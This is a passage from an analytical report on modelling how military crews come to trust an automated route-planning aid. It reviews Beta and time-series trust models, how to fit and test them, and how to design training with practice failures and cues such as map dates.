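| 100 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 162 |

After 100 successes, the failure lowers the crew's trust by only 0.03, but trust needs 162 more successes to recover completely. A long record reduces the trust lost to a failure but also slows its recovery. In Lee and Moray's equation, by contrast, most of the lost trust returns on the next trial.

Two crews with the same trust can also respond differently to a failure, because trust falls further when *a* and *b* are small. A crew with *a* = 80 and *b* = 20 has the same trust, 0.80, as one with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, but the same failure would reduce trust to 0.78 in the first crew and 0.62 in the second. A single questionnaire before the flight wouldn't reveal this difference, so the analyst has to observe how each crew's trust changes after some outcomes.

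Guo and Yang designed the model to fit three earlier findings: that trust depends on previous trust, that failures usually change it more than successes do, and that it stabilises with experience. In the model, though, a success can change trust more than a failure when trust is very low, because there is little left to lose, even though the failure has the larger weight. With the invented weights and *a* + *b* = 10, this happens when trust is below about 0.28.

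If the aid's reliability stays constant at *r*, and *s* and *f* are the amounts added for a success and a failure, trust eventually settles at *rs*/(*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*). For the route aid, *r* is 0.88, so the trust of a crew that discovered every error would settle at 0.71. If trust is the crew's expectation of success, the crew will always underestimate the aid, because it gives each failure three times the weight of a success.

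But the crew in the earlier example discovers only half of the wrong routes it flies, so the aid seems to be right 94% of the time. The crew's trust settles at 0.84, which happens to be close to the aid's true reliability of 0.88, because missing errors raises its trust almost as much as overreacting to the discovered ones lowers it. Training the crew to discover more errors, without changing how strongly it reacts to them, would make its overall expectation less accurate.

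This agreement holds only on average. A crew that keeps a single count has a trust of 0.84 for every map, although the aid is right 95% of the time with current data and 60% with outdated data. If the crew kept separate counts and saw the age of each map, its trust would settle at 0.93 for current data and 0.57 for outdated data. A modeller therefore has to decide how many counts a crew keeps, because the rule doesn't determine this.

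Chance makes a large difference before trust stabilises. If 100 identical crews each accept ten routes, on average 54 see no failure and end with a trust of 0.90, 34 see one failure and end at 0.77, and the remaining 12 end at 0.67 or lower. An analyst who compared their trust after ten flights could easily mistake these differences for differences in personality, even though all the crews used the same aid in the same way.

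The Beta model also ignores the order of events. Five successes followed by a failure give 0.72, and so does a failure followed by five successes. The model is easy to use because it needs only two totals, one for successes and one for failures. But most people would probably trust an aid more if it failed at first and then worked than if it had just failed. Dekarske and colleagues mention recency, the tendency to give recent events more weight, as a possible influence on trust in their experiment. A modeller could allow for recency by shrinking both totals slightly before adding each new outcome.

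Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who had steered four simulated drones with a joystick while looking for threats in the drones' images. Participants could see only one of the two tasks at a time. The drones also reported threats, with a reliability of 70%, 80% or 90%, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model's typical error was 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1, significantly lower than the errors of both Lee and Moray's time-series model and a more recent model by Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek, which treats trust as a hidden quantity and estimates it from the machine's performance and the person's behaviour.

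The result supports a running count, at least for a laboratory task with steady reliability. It doesn't show how people react when reliability changes, which is when a long record becomes a problem. The model also treats a missed threat and a false alarm as identical failures. For a helicopter crew, missing a hostile position is surely worse than making an unnecessary detour, so it would make sense to weight the two errors differently.

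### When the crew learns nothing new

The Beta model leaves trust unchanged when there is no outcome to count, so a crew whose squadron has banned the aid for two months would trust it as much after the ban as before. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, assume instead that an operator without new information drifts back towards their initial belief.

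In their model, the operator's belief about the automation's capability first moves part of the way towards its true capability if information about that capability is available, or part of the way back to the initial belief if it isn't. Trust then moves part of the way towards the belief. Trust therefore lags behind belief, which would explain why trust takes time to fall after a fault and to recover afterwards. Self-confidence follows the operator's belief about their own ability in the same way.

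Suppose that a crew first expected the aid to be right 60% of the time, and that good flights have raised this to 90%. If each flight without the aid moves the expectation a tenth of the remaining way back to 60%, it will be about 70% after ten flights. The Beta model would still give the same trust as before the ban. Researchers can easily find out which model is more accurate by asking crews what they expect of the aid before and after a break.

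In the first step of Gao and Lee's formula, the operator's belief moves towards the automation's true capability. The helicopter crew never observes the route aid's true capability, so the crew's belief should move towards the reliability it perceives, which was 94% in the earlier example. Otherwise the model will gradually remove an error from that belief that the crew has no way to discover.

In Gao and Lee's model, operators switch to automatic control when their preference for it rises above a threshold, and to manual control when it falls below the negative of that threshold. Between the two thresholds, they make no new choice. If they stay in their current mode, two operators with the same trust and self-confidence can behave differently because one was already using the automation. This could help explain why trust ratings sometimes predict reliance poorly.

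### Different people and different conditions

A single linear equation may not capture how some people lose trust quickly and regain it slowly. In Lee and Moray's equation, for example, a ten-point rise in performance and a ten-point fall always have effects of equal size. To describe such people, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) used a switched linear model in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*. The model has one set of coefficients for when the system is doing better than expected and another for when it is doing worse.

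The 51 participants supervised a group of simulated robots searching for 30 survivors. Spreading the robots out sped up the search, but keeping them close together made them better at confirming survivors. Participants adjusted the spread, did subtractions in spare moments, and reported each time their trust rose or fell. Each report counted as a change of five percentage points, and the simulation paused if they had reported nothing for 45 seconds. Performance was measured by comparing the robots' recent rate of finding survivors with their longer-term rate.

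After fitting the model to each person, the researchers sorted people into three groups. They called 59.2% ambivalent, because their trust carried over about equally well in good and bad periods. They called 32.6% pessimistic, because they lost trust quickly and gained it slowly, and about 8% optimistic, because they did the opposite. These percentages correspond to 29, 16 and 4 people, which add up to 49 rather than 51.

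The labels call for some caution because the researchers grouped people only by how strongly earlier trust carried over, not by how they responded to performance. For the pessimistic group, the fitted coefficients for performance are negative in both good and bad periods, so better performance slightly reduces predicted trust and worse performance slightly raises it. It is hard to believe that a third of all users respond this way. More likely, something other than the chosen measure of performance drove their ratings.

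The number of groups also depends partly on sample size. Williams and colleagues chose three because any larger number produced groups of one person. Guo and Yang also found three types, but theirs were the "Bayesian decision maker", the "oscillator" and the "disbeliever". A driving study that Dekarske and colleagues describe divided people into the sceptical and the confident. There is no reason yet to think these are the same kinds of people under different names, so an analyst should not expect to find fixed types among helicopter crews.

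Which model works best depends on the conditions as well as the person. Dekarske and colleagues paired 80 people with simulated search agents. In each 20-second trial, a person and an agent searched a grid for circles with odd-coloured centres. Depending on its colour, the agent then reported 20%, 50% or all of the circles it had found. Participants estimated the total, learned the correct number and rated their trust.

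The agent's capability changed from trial to trial for half of the participants. For the others, it stayed the same for 21 trials at a time, and the agent's way of searching changed instead. A time-series model improved on ordinary regression for the first group. When the researchers tested the models across the two groups, the improvement in predicting the next rating was moderate. Memory seems to matter more when an agent's performance keeps changing, though the two groups also differed in how often they saw new ways of searching.

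*A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-based Recommendations* describes another recent model, the F-DTM, a regression that represents memory as a cumulative sum. Like the totals in the Beta model, this sum gives an old event the same weight as a new one. The paper suggests that models designed for time series might do better, including autoregressive models, the family that includes Lee and Moray's equation.

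### Fitting the rule to people

A crew's own data are seldom enough to fit even a simple rule. The Beta model needs four numbers, including the weight of a failure. A crew that accepts ten routes has a 54% chance of seeing no failures, in which case its ratings contain no information about that weight and the analyst has to estimate it from other people's data.

Using the average of everyone's values is easiest, but the average may describe nobody well. Guo and Yang compromise by fitting the model to each previous user of the machine and treating the spread of the results as a first guess about a new user. The new user rates their trust after every task in a training session and occasionally afterwards, and each rating moves the estimates from the first guess towards values that suit that person.

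In the robot study, Williams and colleagues fitted individual, group and whole-population models to participants' first sessions and tested them on the second. The largest error for any participant was greater with the whole-population model than with the individual models, and smaller with the pessimistic and optimistic group models. The researchers think the individual models had larger maximum errors than the group models because they had overfitted to quirks of the first session that did not recur.

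This is a good argument for groups, but the comparison favours them. If the researchers tested each group's model only on its own members, the optimistic group's maximum error comes from four people and the population model's from all 49. The largest of four errors will usually be smaller than the largest of 49, even when the model is no better. Comparing both models' average errors on the same people would be fairer.

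### Testing it on unseen data

A rule with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost any set of ratings, so the analyst has to test it on ratings that were not used to fit it. Predicting a person's next rating is relatively easy, because it is usually close to the last one. Predicting the ratings for a whole new session is harder, and predicting a new person's ratings is harder still. Guo and Yang left out each of their 39 participants in turn, used the other 38 for the first guess, and then predicted the left-out person's ratings.

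Dekarske and colleagues rescaled each participant's ratings so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. This makes people easier to compare, but it requires ratings from the whole session, so information about later ratings can leak into the test of the model's predictions. A cockpit system could not rescale ratings this way during a flight, and might therefore predict less well than the published model.

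The analyst should also compare the rule with a very simple forecast, such as that trust will stay the same. For an experienced crew, this forecast is hard to improve on. In the invented Beta example, one more success after 100 raises trust by only 0.0002, so a forecast of no change is almost perfect on every flight that seems to go well. It is noticeably wrong only after a visible failure, when trust falls by 0.03. An update rule is most useful on the flights after such failures, but the errors there almost disappear in an average over all flights, so the analyst should report them separately.

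Published errors are difficult to compare for the same reason, and because the scales differ. The F-DTM's typical error of 0.65 is about nine times Guo and Yang's 0.072, but the model isn't necessarily nine times worse. The F-DTM also explains about 70% of the variation in trust. If that percentage and the 0.65 come from the same data, the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. The error is then a little over half the standard deviation, and this ratio is more useful than either number alone.

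An analyst can find some of a model's faults without running a new experiment. Lee and Moray's equation gives ratings above 10 when performance is high, and the coefficients for the pessimistic group have the wrong sign. Errors that follow a pattern can also indicate a fault. If a model's predictions are too high on every flight after a near miss, the weight for failures is probably too small. If they are too high at first and then too low, trust recovers faster than the model predicts, and the analyst may need to give recent events more weight.

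Finally, a rule that predicts trust well can still predict reliance badly. In the study by Ranes and colleagues, Army aviators' trust ratings did not predict how long they kept the automation on. The analyst should therefore compare the second formula's predictions with logs of what crews accepted, checked and rejected, separately for current and outdated maps.

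## Turning the model into training scenarios

An analyst can also run an update rule on practice flights before anyone flies them, to predict what a crew would learn. In a simulator, trainers can control which recommendations the crew receives and whether it later finds out if the aid was right, neither of which a squadron can control on operations. The aim is for the crew to accept good routes and refuse bad ones, so merely raising or lowering its trust achieves little.

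### Choosing what to practise

A course has time for only a few kinds of situation, so the analyst starts with the mistakes that do the most harm. For the invented crew, the analyst can already find these mistakes in the decision log. Suppose again that flying a wrong route does ten times as much harm as discarding a right one.

| Mistake (invented figures) | Per 100 recommendations | Harm of each | Total harm |
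|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a wrong route, outdated map | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| Accepts a wrong route, current map | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Refuses a right route, current map | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Refuses a right route, outdated map | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A fifth of the recommendations come from outdated maps, but they account for 60 of the 84 units of harm, so most of the scenarios should involve outdated maps. These errors are also easier to teach about, because a wrong route from a current map may look exactly like a right one. In that case, practice can only make the crew check more often, which is seldom worth the time when the aid is right 95% of the time with current maps.

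Training scenarios are more often based on accident records and interviews. In *Course of Action Training for Helicopter Pilots*, Archer, Walters and colleagues describe a computer-based trainer for emergency medical pilots. They cite an analysis of 1,165 American helicopter accidents, which found that pilots' decisions played a part in 10% of all the accidents and 15% of the fatal ones. They interviewed 17 pilots to find out which decisions to include, and the pilots said weather and landing sites were the hardest to judge.

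Interviews are a good way to find decisions that pilots know are difficult. But pilots cannot describe a wrong route they flew without noticing, so the analyst still needs the event tree to find such routes.

### Finding the cues

Crews learn little from a scenario unless it contains a cue they can recognise later. For the route aid, the plainest cue is the map's date, if the display shows it. Otherwise the crew needs another cue, such as passing a mast that isn't on the map shortly before the aid recommends the next route.

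Suppose that crews see an unmapped mast on 70% of flights with outdated data and 5% of flights with current data (these figures are also invented). They would see one on 18 flights in 100, and the data would be outdated on 14 of those 18. If sightings are related to the aid's errors only through outdated data, the aid is right 68% of the time after a sighting and 92% of the time without one. A crew that finds a safe route 75% of the time by itself should therefore plan unaided after seeing an unmapped mast and otherwise accept the aid's route.

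This gives about 89 safe routes in 100, compared with 88 if the crew accepts everything and 91 if it can see the map's date. Adding the date to the display would help more than any amount of practice at spotting masts.

A scenario writer should include the mast in about seven out of ten scenarios with an outdated map, and occasionally in one with a current map. If the mast appeared in every outdated-map scenario and in no others, trainees would learn that no mast means a current map, although 6 flights in 100 have an outdated map and no mast.

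The crew also has to notice the cue while busy. Pearson and colleagues found that people with a higher workload trusted an automated map less, and they suggest using their results in training. A scenario writer could do so by repeating some recommendations while the crew handles radio calls and other tasks, since a crew that reads the date in a quiet classroom may not read it in flight.

### How many failures a crew needs to see

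Suppose a crew uses the aid 20 times in training, always with current data. The crew has a 36% chance of seeing no failure at all (0.95 to the twentieth power), and it will see none caused by an outdated map. A squadron could easily create such a course by accident, because it is most likely to have current maps of its training area.

If trainers instead draw practice uses at random from the real mix, each use has an 8% chance of being a failure from outdated data. For any chance *p* per use, the chance of no such failure in *n* uses is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. For a 90% chance of at least one such failure, trainers need the smallest *n* that brings the chance of none below 10%.

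| Practice uses (invented figures) | Chance per use that the crew sees an outdated-data failure | Uses needed |
|---|---|---|
| Real mix, crew learns about every error | 8% | 28 |
| Real mix, crew learns about half of the errors | 4% | 57 |
| Outdated data only, crew learns about every error | 40% | 5 |
| Outdated data only, crew learns about half of the errors | 20% | 11 |

With random draws, what a crew experiences still depends a good deal on luck. Among crews that have five uses with outdated data, 8% see no failures and 9% see four or five. Trainers can avoid this by giving every crew the same number of failures, say two in every five, and shuffling the order. They shouldn't announce the number in a short block, because a crew that had already counted two failures would know that the remaining routes were safe.

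Seeing one failure teaches a crew that outdated maps can make the aid fail, but not how often. Even after ten uses with four failures, someone with no other information could conclude only that the failure rate was probably between about 17% and 69%. Trainers who want the crew to expect a 40% failure rate will have to tell them that rate as well as show them failures.

### The cost of practising on failures

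Practising only with outdated data can make a crew distrust the aid in general, because the aid fails 40% of the time with such data but only 12% of the time overall. In the running-count example, the crew started with a trust of 0.80 and gave each failure three times the weight of a success. Ten uses with outdated maps, including four failures, would reduce its trust to 0.50. If the crew applied this estimate to every map, it would think itself better than the aid, plan every route unaided, and find a safe route 75 times in 100. It would have done better with no training, since accepting every recommendation gives a safe route 88 times in 100.

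Archer and colleagues also made equipment fail more often in their trainer than in reality, to give pilots practice with rare problems. That makes sense for emergency drills, which pilots need to know even if the emergency is rare. It is riskier in training meant to calibrate trust, because the failure rate is part of what trainees learn.

Trainers can start to correct the impression by stating the aid's actual error rates, overall and for each kind of map, before the first exercise. They can then give the crew matched pairs of routes through the same valley in the same weather, one based on a current map and the other on an outdated map. Because only the map differs, the crew can't easily blame a wrong route on the terrain. Ten of these pairs might include four wrong routes from outdated maps and none from current ones.

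The course should end with a block that has the same mix of current and outdated maps as the crew will find on operations. The smallest block that reproduces all the rates exactly has 25 uses. Of these, 20 have current data and include one wrong route, and 5 have outdated data and include two wrong routes. In the running-count model, the result depends on whether the crew keeps one count for all maps or separate counts for current and outdated ones.

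| Training (invented figures) | Trust with one count | Separate counts: current maps | Separate counts: outdated maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Ten uses, outdated data only | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Ten matched pairs, then 25 uses at the real mix | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.46 |

A crew that keeps separate counts for current and outdated maps finishes the longer course with the right policy. It trusts the aid more than itself with current maps and less with outdated ones, so it finds 91 safe routes in 100. It estimates the aid's reliability with outdated maps at 0.46, which is lower than the true 0.60, but both are below the 0.75 at which the crew should prefer the aid.

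A crew that keeps one count for all maps ends with an estimate of 0.67 for every map, plans everything unaided, and finds 75 safe routes. The same 45 exercises can therefore help one crew and harm another. Trainers can tell which has happened by asking the crew what it expects from the aid on each kind of map. This fits the model by Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman, because if trust is perceived reliability in given situations, training has to correct the estimate for each situation.

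### Experiments with practice failures

The best-known experiments on practice failures come from Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin. Participants supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. They could check a diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs to see the readings.

In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey gave some participants false diagnoses during training and only told the others that the aid might fail. Those who had seen false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that 21% of all participants still accepted a false diagnosis in the test. That is about five people, too few to show reliably how much the training reduced such errors.

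Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tried a different kind of failure. Their 24 participants were engineering students, one of whom they excluded for not following instructions. During training, the aid failed to report two of the ten faults for half of the students and reported all ten for the others. The researchers explicitly warned both groups that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it.

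In the test, the aid reported nine faults correctly and then missed one. Among students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice that fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had practised with misses. At the aid's next miss, the figures were 22% and 18%, so the first group seems to have learned from a single miss what it had not learned from the warning.

Practice with misses did not make students check the aid's diagnoses more. Over the first nine faults, both groups looked at about 60% of the readings relevant to each diagnosis. At the end of the test the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students accepted it even though the aid had just missed two faults. The groups differed little, but that comparison is less informative because by then every student had worked through those two misses.

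Trainers should therefore include failures of each function that the crew relies on. If the route aid also warned of nearby masts, practice with wrong routes might not make the crew any more alert to masts it had missed. But distrust can spread between functions, as it did from a pump's display to its controls in Muir and Moray's simulated plant.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested false diagnoses again with 88 engineering students. Half received a false diagnosis at the start of the session, and all received one at the end, after either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses. The final false diagnosis misled 9 of the 44 students (20.4%) who had not received one earlier, but only 2 of the 44 (4.5%) who had.

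Students who experienced the early failure trusted the aid much less at first, and their trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Yet they kept checking thoroughly, looking at 97.4% of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for students without an early failure. This is encouraging for trainers because it suggests that a practice failure can leave a habit of checking after trust has recovered.

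The experiment compared an early failure with no failure, so it can't show whether early failures teach more than late ones. The running-count model can't either, because it doesn't account for the order of events. A cautious training course would probably start with a few correct recommendations, so that the crew learns to work the aid, and then mix in failures.

These results also fall short of what the helicopter crew needs. The failures surprised the students, which taught them to check everything. The helicopter crew has to learn to check outdated maps more than current ones, which is harder to do but takes less effort once learned. The students also had no experience of the system, while military crews may already have firm opinions of their aids. The West Point cadets in the study by Kahn and colleagues paid more attention than the public did to how well tested an adviser was, so stated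 rates may influence military trainees more than civilians.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic, concluding that automation bias, the tendency to let an aid replace one's own search for information, "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and affects experts as well as novices. The Berlin results are compatible with this if "prevented" means eliminated, because a few students still accepted a false diagnosis after practising with one. But a drop from 20.4% to 4.5% would be well worthwhile in a squadron.

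### Explaining why the aid fails

An explanation takes less time than a series of practice flights. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Mary Dzindolet's group studied how an aid's reliability, people's trust in it and their reliance on it are related. In the three experiments, students at Cameron University in Oklahoma again looked for camouflaged soldiers. The group's students performed better if they knew when an aid was likely to err.

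Telling a crew why an aid errs doesn't always tell them when to expect errors. "The aid plans from stored maps, so expect more errors when the map is old" does both. "The aid sometimes errs because terrain is complicated" gives the crew no cue, and may only make errors seem excusable. If that explanation persuaded the invented crew to accept every route, then for every 100 routes they would discard 4 fewer right ones but fly 12 wrong ones instead of 8. Trainers would see trust rise after the briefing and might think the briefing had worked.

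Telling operators how often the aid is right isn't enough by itself either. In one of the group's experiments described earlier, students knew how often the aid was right but still made more mistakes when it was wrong. The Berlin experiment is a less direct test, because the warned students heard that the aid could fail but not how often or under what conditions.

### Making sure that trainees learn the answer

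If crews learn about only half of the aid's errors, they need about twice as many practice uses to see the same number of failures. A simulator can reveal every error, but someone has to make sure it does. *The Application of Automation Systems for Training* (Anania, Killilea and Atkinson, 2018) describes training for the US Navy's P-8A patrol aircraft, in which one instructor may teach three people at once, typically in different scenarios, while playing the rest of the crew. Individual feedback sometimes becomes secondary, so an automatic summary after each exercise would be more dependable.

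The summary should include routes that the crew rejected, because a simulator is the best place for the crew to discover that they have been refusing good advice.

It should also judge the decision separately from the result. In the trainer that Archer and colleagues designed, chance affects the weather and other events, so a pilot can make the same decisions twice and get different results. Afterwards, pilots see what they decided, how long they took, how risky each decision was and what else they could have done, and they can replay the mission with an instructor. A helicopter crew that accepted a route from an outdated map and landed safely should likewise learn that it took a 40% risk, and whether the route was wrong.

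Anania and colleagues point out that an instructor may not be able to tell whether a trainee's mistake was the trainee's own, came from the automation, or came from misunderstanding its purpose. In some scenarios, trainers can ask the crew to plan its own route before it sees the aid's. If the crew had a safe route and abandoned it for the aid's wrong one, the aid misled the crew. If both routes were wrong, the crew also needs practice at planning.

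These scenarios also measure how often the crew succeeds alone, which trainers need to know before they can teach the crew when to accept the aid's routes. Anania and colleagues cite research in which aids improved performance when they were right more than about 70% of the time and could worsen it below that. This is a useful warning about an aid that is right 60% of the time, but the threshold should depend on the operator. It is 75% for the invented crew, while even outdated maps would be worth using for a crew that finds a safe route only half of the time.

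### Testing acceptance by condition

After the course, trainers need to test the crew on new scenarios without feedback, and record separately how often it accepts routes based on current maps and routes based on outdated ones. A fall in overall acceptance could mean that the crew has learned to refuse routes from outdated maps, or that it has begun to distrust the aid altogether.

Before training, the invented crew accepted 90% of routes from outdated maps. If that rate had not changed, the crew would accept six or fewer of ten such routes only about 1% of the time, so ten outdated-map scenarios are enough to detect a large change in one crew. Trainers should include at least as many scenarios with current maps, where acceptance ought to stay high. They should also test some crews with the same amount of practice but without the special scenarios, because crews may improve just by using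 the aid more.

The log of checks isn't enough to show that a crew has checked properly. In the study by Reichenbach and colleagues, the final false diagnosis misled 11 students. Five of them had looked at every reading needed to expose it, but four of those five couldn't correctly report what the readings had shown. In an experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 11 of the 18 participants who accepted a false diagnosis had looked at all the necessary information. Participants who spotted the error spent longer on each reading than usual, while those who missed it did not.

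Trainers can copy Reichenbach and colleagues' method of stopping the simulation as soon as the participant has decided and asking what the readings showed. For the route aid, they might ask for the map's date and the nearest hazard on the paper chart. A crew that can't answer has probably opened the chart out of habit.

Trying the scenarios on civilians first may save crews' time. Shortland, Cohn and colleagues recruited 263 civilians without medical or triage training for a pilot study of simulated triage with AI decision aids, to examine how trust forms without expertise. Novices could show whether a scenario's instructions are clear, but the final test still needs crews, because novices couldn't show whether an experienced crew would notice the scenario's cues. Archer and colleagues planned to interview pilots and instructors about how effective the team's trainer seemed, but favourable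 answers wouldn't show that decisions had improved.

### How training goes wrong

If the failures in training are too obvious, a crew learns to catch only obvious ones. Suppose every wrong route in training crosses a charted mountain, so the crew's checks catch them all, but in operations they catch only half. A crew that checks every route based on an outdated map would expect to fly 4 wrong routes in 100 but would actually fly 8. Scenario writers can reduce this problem by using errors found in tests of the real aid, including routes that pass only slightly too close to a hazard.

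Crews may also learn cues that exist only in the simulator. If the exercises with outdated maps always take place at dusk, or the instructor goes quiet before a failure, crews can do well without reading the map's date. Testing them with a different instructor and different terrain would expose some of these cues. A test flight in the real aircraft would expose more, because its display may show the date in smaller type or on another page.

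The effects of training may fade too. Students in the Berlin experiments met the practice failures and took the test in the same session, so the results can't show what remains after a month. Trainers could plan refresher training with Gao and Lee's model, in which an operator without new information drifts back towards an initial belief. Suppose the crew expected 88% before the course and 60% with outdated maps after it, and each flight without new information removes a tenth of the remaining difference. After eight flights the crew's expectation would pass 75%, and they would start accepting routes from outdated maps again. The rate of drift is invented, but trainers could measure the real one by asking crews for their expectations at intervals.

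Experience in operations can undo the training even if crews forget nothing. A crew that is short of time might accept routes from outdated maps. If it discovers only half of the errors, the aid will appear to succeed 80% of the time, and the crew might reasonably conclude that the trainers exaggerated the problem. A good briefing would warn crews to expect this and explain that some uneventful flights are lucky.

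Software updates create a different problem, because they can make a lesson wrong even when the crew remembers it perfectly. If an update raises the aid's reliability with outdated maps from 60% to 85%, a crew that keeps planning unaided on those flights loses two safe routes in every 100 without finding out.

More practice might not correct the crew's opinion either. If the crew in the running-count example learned about every error and still gave failures triple weight, its trust with outdated maps would settle at 0.65, below the 0.75 at which the crew would start to accept them, so trainers would have to tell the crew the new rate.

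An update can also change what a cue means. If the display began to show the date the aid last downloaded its map, rather than the date somebody last surveyed the ground, every map would look new. Crews trained to rely on the date would accept routes from outdated maps more confidently than crews without that training. After each update, the squadron should repeat the tests of the aid on terrain with known hazards, check that each cue still distinguishes good routes from bad ones, and tell crews what has changed before they fly with the new version.

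## Judging what a cognitive model leaves out in military use

A crew may know exactly how reliable the updated aid is and still not be free to act on that knowledge. The models described so far are cognitive: they explain a crew's reliance on the aid by what the crew believes about it, expects and infers from outcomes. But military operators also follow orders, work in groups, face danger and have enemies. A modeller can meet many of the objections these factors raise by adding a branch or a number to the model, though finding evidence for the new number is usually the hard part.

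### Orders, rules and lack of time

Orders can dictate how much a crew relies on a decision aid, whatever the crew believes about it. Rules of engagement, which state when a force may fire, and doctrine often have a similar but less direct effect, because they determine which responses a crew would have to justify afterwards.

The modeller can put the order before the crew's response in the event tree, so that trust affects only the choices the order leaves open. Trust may then turn out to matter little. Suppose helicopters fly in formation on 70 flights in 100, and orders require every crew in the formation to accept the aid's route. (These figures are invented, like the others for the route aid.) In the earlier calculation, checking every route from an outdated map reduced wrong routes from 12 in 100 to 5.6. If the crew can make these checks on only 30 flights in 100, it still flies about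 10 wrong routes in 100. Changing the order to allow the checks on every flight would prevent another 4.5.

Orders to use the aid can also mislead an analyst who infers trust from use. If the crew is ordered to accept the aid's route on 70% of flights and chooses to accept it on half of the rest, the log shows an acceptance rate of 85%.

Kelly and colleagues cite Toshiyuki Inagaki's argument that some events happen too fast for operators to adjust their trust or make a decision, so the automation needs the authority to act. For slower events, a modeller can add a branch for whether the crew has time to check a route. If the crew has time to check only half of the routes from outdated maps, it flies 8.8 wrong routes in 100 instead of 5.6.

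The figure of 8.8 assumes that lack of time is unrelated to the aid's errors. But a newly arrived enemy unit may cause both, by making the map wrong and forcing the crew to choose another route within seconds. The crew would then miss its checks mainly on the flights that most needed them, and 8.8 would be too low.

### Peers, commanders and institutions

A crew also judges an aid by the people responsible for it. In *A Relational Approach to Trust-Building*, a paper from Britain's Alan Turing Institute for NATO's science organisation, Barrett-Taylor and Byrne object to studying one person and one machine in isolation. They adopt a philosophical distinction in which people can betray us but objects can only disappoint us. A parachutist depends on the canopy but trusts the people who made, packed and maintained it. For the route aid, these people would include the surveyors, the staff who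 load new maps and the company that writes the software.

Suppose the crew learns that the survey office has been putting new dates on old surveys. A running count would leave the crew's trust unchanged, because none of its own flights has gone differently, but the crew would surely expect less of the aid. The modeller can reply that the news changes an input to the model, the crew's estimate of how many maps are really current. This seems right, and it keeps the explanation cognitive. The reply is less convincing when the crew doubts whether the people behind the aid care what happens to the crew.

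Barrett-Taylor and Byrne also criticise organisations for treating distrust as an obstacle to remove, when users may have good grounds for it. They plan to interview people in UK defence using a diagram of the people, components and beliefs behind a particular system, and to ask each interviewee which of these they trust. The paper gives modellers a reason to look for institutional sources of trust, but it has no results from this method, so it doesn't indicate how large their effects are.

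*Organizational Trust in the Canadian Forces*, a review by Adams, Thomson and colleagues (2008), gives more detail about institutions but less about machines. It found that people may trust an organisation as an abstract system or through a person who represents it, such as a leader or someone who deals with outside partners. The organisation's practices, culture and support for its members also affect trust. Most of the reviewed research on the effects of this trust concentrated on leaders and paid little attention to the wider system.

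The review is not about trust in machines, so applying its findings to a route aid is an analogy. The analogy is plausible because an instructor or a company representative usually introduces the crew to an aid. But an endorsement doesn't always produce trust. In the air traffic planning trial from the review by Kelly and colleagues, controllers sometimes distrusted plans even from colleagues on their own team.

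A modeller can include peers by letting each crew count other crews' outcomes. Suppose twelve crews each accept ten routes and discover half of the wrong ones. A crew that knows only about its own flights has a 66% chance of not learning of any error caused by an outdated map. If the crews share what they discover, the chance falls below 1%.

But crews also repeat stories. In the running-count example, one failure reduced a new crew's trust from 0.80 to 0.62. If the crew hears about that failure from three people and counts it as three failures, its trust falls to 0.42. The modeller therefore needs to know how stories spread through the squadron as well as how many errors the aid makes.

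### What pilots' trust in a collision-avoidance system rested on

Studies of the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System show how such stories work among real operators. The system, which entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014, takes control when it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. Because it acts without the pilot's approval, it is not strictly a decision aid, but pilots can override it.

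In 2016, Joseph Lyons, Nhut Ho and their colleagues published a study of test pilots. The pilots' trust depended on whether the system avoided needless activations, whether it flew the escape roughly as a pilot would, and whether training had shown them that it worked. In 2017, Ho, Lyons and others reported interviews with operational F-16 pilots from the first year of a longer study. These pilots generally trusted the system appropriately and kept some healthy scepticism. They tended to attribute its faults to hardware and mentioned the lives it had saved as a reason for trusting it.

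A pilot may fly for years without needing such a rescue, so personal experience offers little evidence of how well the system performs one. Reports of saved aircraft provide that evidence, and it is unusually clear, because an aircraft that pulled up from a dive at the ground has plainly escaped danger. An uneventful flight on the route aid's recommendation is much weaker evidence.

These findings fit a cognitive account quite well if the update rule includes evidence from other people. The rule also needs to account for what pilots blame for a fault, since a pilot who blames a sensor may still trust the software. But interviews can't show how much each influence raised trust. That would require comparing pilots who had heard about the rescues with similar pilots who had not, which is hardly possible in a small community where everyone hears about them.

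### Fear and loyalty

Danger can increase how much trust an operator needs before relying on an aid. Kelly and colleagues cite a study of fighter aircraft in which ratings of the demand for trust correlated with perceived risk and the probability of bad consequences. A modeller can represent this with a threshold that rises with danger, or with a term like the one Raeth and Reising used to limit how far trust recovers.

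Neither method captures how fear may affect the operator's own performance. Air traffic controllers interviewed about future tools worried that a failure would raise their stress, because they would have to take over and would be wondering why the tool had failed. If fear reduced the route-aid crew's own success rate from 75% to 55%, the crew would do better to accept the aid's routes even when its maps were outdated, since those routes are right 60% of the time. An instructor reading the log would mistake that better choice for over-reliance.

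Loyalty may affect reliance differently, by making checks more burdensome. Suppose the burden of a check is normally 10% of the harm done by a wrong route. As calculated earlier, a check is worthwhile if its burden is below 4% for current maps or 32% for outdated ones, so the crew should check only outdated maps. Then the squadron commander publicly praises the aid, which makes any crew that questions its routes seem disloyal. If this raises the burden to 35%, the crew stops checking, although it expects as much of the aid as before.

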